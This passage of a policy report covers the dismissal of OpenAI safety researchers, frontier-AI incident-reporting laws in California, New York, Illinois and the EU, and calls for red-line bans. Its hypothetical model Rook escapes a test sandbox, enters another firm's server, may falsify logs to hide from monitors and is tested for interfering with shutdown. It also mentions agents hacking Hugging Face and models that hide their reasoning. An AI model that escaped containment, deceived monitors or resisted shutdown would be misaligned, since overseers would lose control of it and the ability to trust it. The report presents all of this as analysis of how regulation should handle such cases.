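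After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR investigate. METR's team, including Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research, worked in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Korbak was the team's main technical contact.

Korbak and Balesni also worried about new model designs. Current models write out much of their reasoning as text, which people can read for signs of misbehaviour. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable but harder to monitor. Balesni proposed that companies agree not to build such models. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, he sent him a version of the proposal without company secrets.

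On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique of this kind. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak, and its investigators named Greenblatt as a suspect, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the Signal app. A week later OpenAI fired all three. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

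OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that there was "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denies that it fired them for raising safety concerns. The full statement is in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company also told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

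The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its case against her unclear.

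Criticism alone seems an unlikely reason for the firings, since many OpenAI employees had criticised the pace of AI development without losing their jobs, and the company's chief scientist had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But the three researchers had also pressed for outsiders to see more. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi concedes that OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence. Protecting a secret does not explain why the company wouldn't tell the researchers what they had done, though its lawyers may have advised against putting that in writing.

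The "Right to Warn" principles would not have settled this dispute, which is about the exception for trade secrets. The three could criticise OpenAI in public before and after their dismissal, so a ban on criticism was not at issue. They also weren't seeking protection for revealing secrets as a last resort, since they say they revealed none. OpenAI both investigated the alleged breach and judged it. Meta and Anthropic had kept the same kind of power over outside testers by reserving the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

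The safe-harbour proposal doesn't cover employees either. METR had OpenAI's permission to investigate, but investigators also need employees who will answer their questions. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right to fire him. Employees can't tell from OpenAI's statement what they must avoid.

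On 8 October the three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Agreeing is easy, as thezvi points out, and clear rules would be better evidence of the company's commitment.

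Anthropic's agreement with METR that month included such a rule. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR's staff, except in categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as "model architectures". The rule gives employees a clearer idea of what they may say. But it would also stop them from telling METR about a new design that hides a model's reasoning, which is what worried Korbak and Balesni.

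## 2025 to 2026: protocols and incident reports become legal duties

Companies can drop their voluntary promises to employees and outside testers, or to follow a safety protocol, whenever they want. In 2024 California's legislators tried to turn several such promises into law. Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. None of the American state laws that followed contains such a ban.

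### The letters about SB 1047 and the veto

Some of the scientists behind earlier statements wrote in support of the bill. In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig called it the bare minimum for effective regulation. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies, some of them from OpenAI, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

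OpenAI's management opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive companies out of California. Meta also opposed it, and eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress asked Newsom for a veto. Anthropic requested amendments and got many of them. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Altman had also asked the Senate for federal rules in 2023, but Congress had not passed any, so stopping the bill meant having no rules for the time being.

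Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He called it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). He objected partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

Newsom also announced a working group of experts, whose proposals became the basis for the next bill, SB 53. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047, co-led the group. In June 2025 it recommended more transparency, third-party assessment, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful events. SB 53, now law, singles out the largest models as SB 1047 did, so that focus was probably not Newsom's decisive objection to the earlier bill.

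### What California requires now

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the computation that went into training it, which must exceed 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

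- publish a safety protocol, follow it and review it at least once a year
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part
- send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
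- give employees who work on such risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company

The protocol has to describe how the company approaches ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights and the use of outside evaluators. But the law doesn't set thresholds or require a minimum amount of outside evaluation. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own protocol.

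This makes promises like those companies made in Seoul legally binding for as long as the promises remain in the protocol. A company can still remove a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when SB 53 was already in force. The law may even discourage ambitious protocols, because each extra promise is another one the attorney general could act against a company for breaking.

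The deadline for model reports is a clearer improvement. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the release. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report by the time they make the model available to others. Developers could still argue that a release falls under the exception for access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, especially if they call the release experimental, as Google did.

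SB 53 protects whistleblowers less broadly than the "Right to Warn" letter proposed. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These provisions don't cover contractors, or disclosures to the public or to outside evaluators such as METR.

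The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be fined. A two-month lead over a rival could easily be worth more than that, so the fine alone may not stop a company from cutting tests. The damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation may still be worse than the fine. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report incidents, but the clause on fines refers only to large ones.

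### New York and Illinois adopt the same template

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

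The final text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, most of which matches SB 53 word for word, including the definitions of a frontier model and a critical safety incident. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, and its fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners and share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting requirements without a new law.

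New York's final act omits the outside audit and the whistleblower protection that were in earlier drafts, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* by the policy firm MultiState.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must report incidents from 1 January 2027, but they don't have to publish a protocol or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028.

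Suppose Corvid, the maker of Rook, hires an audit firm in 2028. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and Corvid can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditors see unredacted documents, though Corvid may require them to read these on its premises without taking copies. They write a report on whether Corvid has substantially complied, where it has not, and how good its internal controls are. Corvid has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

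The auditors check whether Corvid followed the law and its own protocol, but they don't have to judge whether Rook is safe. If the protocol promises 300 attempts to get help with a pathogen, they can confirm that Corvid's staff made 300 attempts. Corvid could pass even if 300 is far too few. The audit is still a closer check than Wang and colleagues could make of the White House commitments from public documents.

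California took a weaker step towards outside checks on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The law expressly does not require developers to hire one, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court could treat an audit under the new standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. The two laws could make it easier to find a competent auditor, which Illinois will require large developers to do.

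### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer must test such a model (including by attacking it), reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers took effect a year later.

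In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a developer sends its protocol and a report on each model to the AI Office and publishes summaries where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the AI Act with the Californian and New York laws, which generally rely on developers to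 assess and disclose their own risks. The code's rule on evaluators goes somewhat further than self-assessment, though its exceptions leave much to the developer's judgement.

### The duties side by side

As of December 2026, the duties in California and the European Union are in force, while those in New York and Illinois are not. The table omits SB 813 and AB 1405 because neither requires developers to undergo an audit.

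| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; protocol and audit 1 January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
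| Published protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Summary where needed, under the code |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Not required; developer describes its approach | Not required; developer describes its approach | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Serious incident | Certain deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm; or dangerous deception of the developer | Same as California | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; major disruption of infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
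| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
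| Whether the public sees it | No; yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | No; yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | No; yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | No general duty to publish |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

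In the three states, a 24-hour warning goes to whichever authority fits the danger, such as the police.

For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine would be $600 million under the European law and $1 million for one violation under the Californian law.

### When Rook enters another firm's server

The states' shared definition of a critical safety incident covers four kinds of event:

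- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

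A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control.

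Suppose Corvid tests Rook's hacking skills on 1 March 2027. Rook gets out of its sealed environment and enters another firm's server. Corvid's engineers find out on 6 March. Nobody has been harmed, Rook has not touched any model weights, and the firm can repair the damage for a few thousand dollars.

Under all three state laws, whether Corvid must report this depends on how Rook got out. If Rook used a software flaw and did not deceive anyone at Corvid, Corvid does not have to file an incident report. Entering the server is a cyberattack, but the damage is far below the catastrophic level, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

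The answer may change if Rook falsified its logs to hide its actions from Corvid's monitors. The staff designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. Corvid would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The laws don't explain how to measure this, and Corvid makes the judgement before any official hears of the event.

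If Corvid recognises on 6 March that the event qualifies, its report is due in California by 21 March. In New York and Illinois, the report is due within 72 hours of Corvid learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which means by 9 March. The five days before anyone noticed do not count towards any of these deadlines. If Rook had escaped in December 2026 instead, California would be the only one of the three states to require a report.

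Corvid's duty to report in Europe depends partly on whether it signed the code. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, and Rook has probably not caused any that qualify. But the code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved. If this breach is serious, a signatory would have until 11 March to report it. Corvid might dispute that the breach is serious, and might also argue that the rules do not yet cover a model it has not placed on the European market.

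Under New York's original RAISE Act, Corvid would probably have had to report Rook's escape within 72 hours. That version defined a "safety incident" more broadly, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, and included signs that a model might do critical harm, such as acting on its own without a user's request. Amendments replaced that definition in March 2026, less than four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

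Amendments also narrowed SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they limited some kinds of incident to those causing actual harm, cut the top fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the assessments of internal use from public disclosure. There is a case for limiting reports, since an office that receives a report of every minor test failure may miss the serious ones. But the harm requirement excludes near misses, and reports of those give other developers a chance to fix a flaw before someone dies.

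The states might still learn about Rook in other ways. All three let members of the public report a critical safety incident, so the server's owner could report the escape, although officials don't have to review the report. Corvid might also mention it in its regular summary of risks from internal use. But other developers might not learn of the flaw, because the reports are confidential and the yearly summaries leave out names. California's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027.

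### How far the laws came from the statements

The companies' own protocols are the clearest influence on the laws. SB 53's opening findings describe such protocols as an industry best practice that the major developers had already established voluntarily, and add that not all developers report enough. New York's findings use nearly the same words. This supports Anthropic's claim that the principles behind its protocol helped inform both laws, though OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR could make a similar claim. The findings are also consistent with the Seoul commitments, but SB 53 does not mention them.

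The expert report's influence on SB 53 is equally well documented, because the legislature cites it in the law's findings. The report also links the law to the campaign for outside testing, because one of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, co-wrote the paper behind the 2024 safe-harbour letter. However, none of the state laws includes a safe harbour for outside testers. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted SB 813, says the bill carries out one of the panel's main recommendations. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026), names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source and describes a version that would have set up a new AI standards commission, a provision legislators later removed.

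The states copied from one another more directly than from any joint statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two states' laws. A few of California's decisions, including the requirement of injury before some kinds of incident count, therefore shaped the rules in three states.

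Bengio had signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Ditchley statement before he chaired one of the working groups that drafted the European code of practice. His role does not show that the statements changed the code, because the Commission chose him for his expertise and many other experts and companies commented on the drafts.

The open letters probably influenced the American laws. The pause letter called for auditing and certification, and Bengio and colleagues called for registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection. All of these now exist in some form in at least one state. But SB 53's findings do not cite any open letter, and legislators could have borrowed the same measures from aviation, finance or cybersecurity. New York's registration duty is also weaker than the one Bengio and colleagues requested, because companies must file details about their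 owners and contacts rather than about each model before training.

The letters supporting SB 1047 had a more traceable, though indirect, effect. They were part of the dispute that led Newsom to appoint the working group. The bill's critics contributed just as much to that outcome, since he appointed the group while rejecting the bill.

### Companies lobbied on both sides

By 2025 Anthropic had moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to open support for SB 53. An analysis for the California Assembly lists Anthropic as a supporter alongside civil society groups, labour organisations and AI safety groups. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless amended. According to the analysis,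 some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

The Chamber of Progress argued that developers would spend time and money on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could slow innovation and strengthen the largest companies, according to *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols* (Jacobs, 2025). The warning about strengthening the largest companies is weaker under the final text, since most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A company nearing that threshold would still face new costs that an established rival has already paid.

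After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed the chance to align it with federal rules, and Meta called it constructive. Both had opposed SB 1047. SB 53 required much less of them, because they had already published protocols and the bill did not ban the release of dangerous models. A law that makes rivals write protocols too may be an advantage for companies that already have them.

Industry pressure is easiest to trace in New York. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed scaling back the act after technology companies lobbied against it. Her amendments brought it closer to California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This sequence suggests that lobbying helped weaken the act, but Hochul may also have wanted companies to face the same rules in both states.

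### Washington tries to override the states

The companies' preference for a single national standard became a campaign to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz later promised to try again, calling a patchwork of state standards "cataclysmic". Supporters failed to get a similar ban into that year's defence bill.

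President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at state AI laws, but it did not cancel any of them. An article in JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that challenging a state law, for example for impeding trade between states, would take further action by federal agencies or a court case. It advised companies in early 2026 to assume that California's and New York's requirements still stood.

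States continued to legislate. Illinois passed its law seven months after the order, and California added SB 813 and AB 1405 two months later. At the beginning of October 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that he had opposed three federal attempts to block state regulation and would keep defending the state's laws. He also wrote that he and attorneys general of both parties had urged Congress to regulate large AI developers. These positions are compatible because Congress could set a national minimum and let states demand more.

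Bonta can also act under older state laws. When he sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, his office accused the company of creating a public nuisance and using unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

The three state laws already allow for a federal reporting system. California and New York may let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports if it is at least substantially equivalent to their own. Illinois would let a developer comply with its whole act by following a federal standard, but only if that standard also requires comparable independent audits. A federal standard without audits would leave the Illinois requirement in place, unless Congress or a court expressly overrode it.

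## September 2025 to March 2026: calls for prohibitions

Between September 2025 and March 2026, campaigners published three joint statements calling for bans on building particular kinds of AI system. The new American state laws regulate how large developers work but contain no such bans. Many signatories had spent years calling for tests of AI systems. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed all three statements.

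One reason for the shift to calls for prohibitions is that government testers could not stop a release, and companies could change the thresholds they had promised in Seoul to respect. A government prohibition would remove developers' control over both the threshold and the decision to release.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, one of the signatories, wrote that humans usually learn to handle powerful technologies through trial and error, but that with AI "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes". If he is right, testing a finished system may come too late, so a prohibition would have to cover development as well as release.

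Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, gave a more political reason in CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban*. He said he sympathised with the heads of AI companies, who feel "an irresistible pressure to keep going" because a rival might overtake them. He wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

### What the three texts ask for

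Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines and make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

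The organisers do not endorse any particular line, but they give ten examples. Six restrict what people do with AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or pass itself off as human. The other four restrict the systems themselves. They would bar developers from releasing, without controls, agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, and from deploying systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. They would also bar the development of systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without permission, or that cannot be switched off if people lose control of them. Leaving the choice of lines open made the call easier to sign, but it left diplomats with the hardest task, which is agreeing on the lines.

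About 200 people signed at the launch, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. By 30 July 2026 the organisers counted more than 90 organisations and 300 people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed. Z.ai also signed, despite having missed its Seoul deadline.

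The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. It is 30 words long and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the text above it describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement says the ban should not be lifted before there is both broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

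More than 700 people had signed the statement when it came out, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. The count passed 50,000 soon afterwards and stood at 71,390 on 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015, which may be a later count. The signatories include computer scientists, Prince Harry, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Tegmark wrote to the heads of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign.

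*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from March, is much longer, with 33 principles on subjects from monopolies to family life. It repeats the ban on superintelligence with one small change. The October statement requires a consensus that superintelligence *will* be built safely, while the declaration requires only a consensus that it *can* be. A scientist might well believe that it can be but doubt that it will be, for example because she thinks a safe method exists but does not trust a hurried company to use it.

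The declaration is more specific on three of the older demands:

- **Testing.** Companies would have to test chatbots before release, "like drugs", for effects such as more suicidal thoughts or worse mental illness.
- **Oversight.** Highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control would need a review before development starts, by independent overseers with the power to prohibit them.
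- **Liability.** Developers and deployers would answer in law for defects, false claims about what a system can do, and poor safety controls. Executives could face criminal penalties for prohibited products aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

There is no duty to report incidents. The closest principle to one is that when a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible.

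More than 200 organisations endorsed the declaration, though a few appear on the list twice. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and many small businesses. The individuals who endorsed it include Bannon, Rice, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who had also signed the pause letter.

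### Why a ban still needs tests

Stuart Russell denied that the October statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. He has a point, since nobody says that governments have banned new medicines because companies must show that a drug is safe before selling it. But a drug company may make the drug and test it on volunteers to get that evidence. The prohibition would cover development, so nobody could gather evidence from the system itself.

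Scientists would have to base their consensus on weaker models, theory, or proofs about a design that nobody has built. The statement does not specify who would decide when they had reached it, or what share of them would have to agree.

Enforcing the ban raises a similar problem, because an inspector must recognise superintelligence before it exists. Suppose she has 1,000 intellectual tasks with the best human result on each, and a new model beats that result on 960. The model counts as superintelligent if "essentially all" means 95% of tasks, but not if it means 99%. Either way, the company has already built it. For the ban to work, someone would have to choose an earlier warning sign, such as the amount of computation in a training run or a lower score on the same tasks.

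The declaration's review would happen even earlier, before development, when there is only a plan. Reviewers would have to predict whether people could control the system. They would also have to predict whether the rule applies, since it covers only systems whose controllability is "not obvious".

### One red line as an inspection

One of the red-lines examples is a ban on developing AI systems that people cannot immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control. The declaration's off-switch principle is similar. An inspector could apply the ban to Rook, Corvid's hypothetical model, roughly as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

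1. Corvid gives her a list of every machine that runs Rook, 4,000 copies in all. She compares it with electricity and network records, because nobody can switch off a copy they don't know about.
2. In a sealed replica of Corvid's systems, testers give Rook a long task along with access to the program that can stop it. Then they begin a shutdown. They do this 300 times and count how often Rook interferes.
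3. On a day that Corvid does not know in advance, she orders a full shutdown. Corvid's staff may not use any software that Rook can reach, since a model that had escaped control might have altered it.
4. She times how long the last copy takes to stop, and checks for a day that none restarts.
5. Rook passes if it never interfered and every copy stopped within 60 seconds and stayed off.

The 60 seconds are arbitrary. A model that carries out thousands of actions a minute could do serious damage in that time, while a hospital that relies on Rook may need longer to switch to something else without hurting patients. The example also doesn't specify which copies count. On a strict reading, the line would ban publishing the weights of any model, since the developer can't stop other people's copies.

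A pass would not prove much about the case that worries the signatories. As in the pathogen tests, 300 clean trials could easily miss a resistance rate of one in a thousand, and at that rate about four of the 4,000 copies would resist a real shutdown. Rook might also cooperate because it recognises the drill. Since the line prohibits development, the inspector should arrive before Rook is finished, when its final abilities are still unknown.

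Compliance with other prohibitions would be harder to check. The hacking example covers AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, so whether a model is prohibited depends on how fast the defenders are. If software companies halved their repair times, the same model might become legal.

### What the polls show

Both campaigns against superintelligence published polls. According to the Center for AI Safety, the poll released with the October statement found that about two in three American adults thought superintelligence should not be created, at least until it is proven safe and controllable. The headline of Hardin's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, summarizes this as "Poll Shows Americans Don't Want It", without the condition.

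For the declaration, pollsters asked 1,004 likely American voters through web panels in March 2026, and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. The campaign reports that:

- 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe
- 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms
- 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI
- respondents preferred human control to speed by 8 to 1

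In a random sample of that size, chance alone would move a result of 69% by about three points either way. The wording probably matters more. Few people would ask for a machine that nobody has shown to be safe, and the question, as the campaign summarises it, leaves out drawbacks such as delayed medicines or a Chinese lead. "Proven safe" is also a stricter test than scientific consensus. The pollster also presents control and speed as alternatives, which makes it easy to choose control.

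The polls are decent evidence that the public would not be hostile to a politician who backed such a ban, and the similar results five months apart make a fluke unlikely. They are poor evidence of political demand, because people can agree with a proposal in a survey without ever voting on the basis of it or writing to anyone about it. None of the four results that the declaration's organisers highlight concerns independent evaluation, testing before release or incident reporting, so inferring support for those measures from these figures would be a guess.

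Polls would matter much more if a government adopted the October statement, since a survey is the obvious way to measure "strong public buy-in". A change in the wording of a survey question could then help to lift the ban. The signatories did not say how strong the buy-in must be, or whether the public of one country could decide for other countries.

### Objections and replies

The policy writer Dean Ball complained that the superintelligence statement did not explain how to implement a moratorium, and that implementing one would be very difficult. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus are useful because they motivate people to work out the details. His reply is a reasonable defence of a first statement, but a weaker defence of the declaration, which came five months later with 33 principles and still repeated the ban without defining superintelligence.

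Verification is the more serious difficulty. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that inspectors can verify and audit. The organisers of the red-lines call suggest an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They point out that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

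The chemical precedent is less helpful than it seems, because inspectors cannot measure an ability to deceive the way they can weigh a nerve agent, and the figure covers only what states declared. Large data centres are a better comparison because they are hard to hide. An inspector could probably confirm more easily that a company had not started an enormous training run than that a finished model obeys a prohibition.

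At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a non-binding pledge, and the United States and China did not, according to Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while adversaries move fast.

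Supporters of red lines answer that rivals have made such agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The organisers also cite the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller states concluded without the largest military powers. That treaty is a poor precedent for AI because dozens of countries could make landmines, so each one that gave them up made a difference. Nearly all the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, which both stayed out of the Spanish pledge.

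### The end-of-2026 deadline

Governments will not meet the deadline in the red-lines call. Even under the organisers' own timetable, a treaty with working enforcement would have come after it. They hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would define more, and that a General Assembly resolution or a group of ministers would open negotiations by the end of the year.

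The organisers held six workshops in five countries and say that the same six risks came up independently at each, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and children's safety. Since the same campaign convened all six workshops, this is weak evidence of agreement among states. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that governments' perceptions of the risks differ sharply, particularly between richer and poorer countries.

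Some officials have adopted the campaign's language. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called in September 2026 for red lines with independent verification. Two weeks later, 22 leaders signed a call for control of frontier models, but it sets no thresholds and is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

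States had discussed autonomous weapons, one of the ten examples, at the UN for over a decade. On 21 November, talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

Four days later, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Russia had proposed the draft. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), which counts 42 abstentions, reports that the draft excludes military uses and that the disputes were mainly over sharing technology and preventing monopolies. The full Assembly was due to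 consider the draft in December. Adopting it would not create the red lines the signatories asked for.

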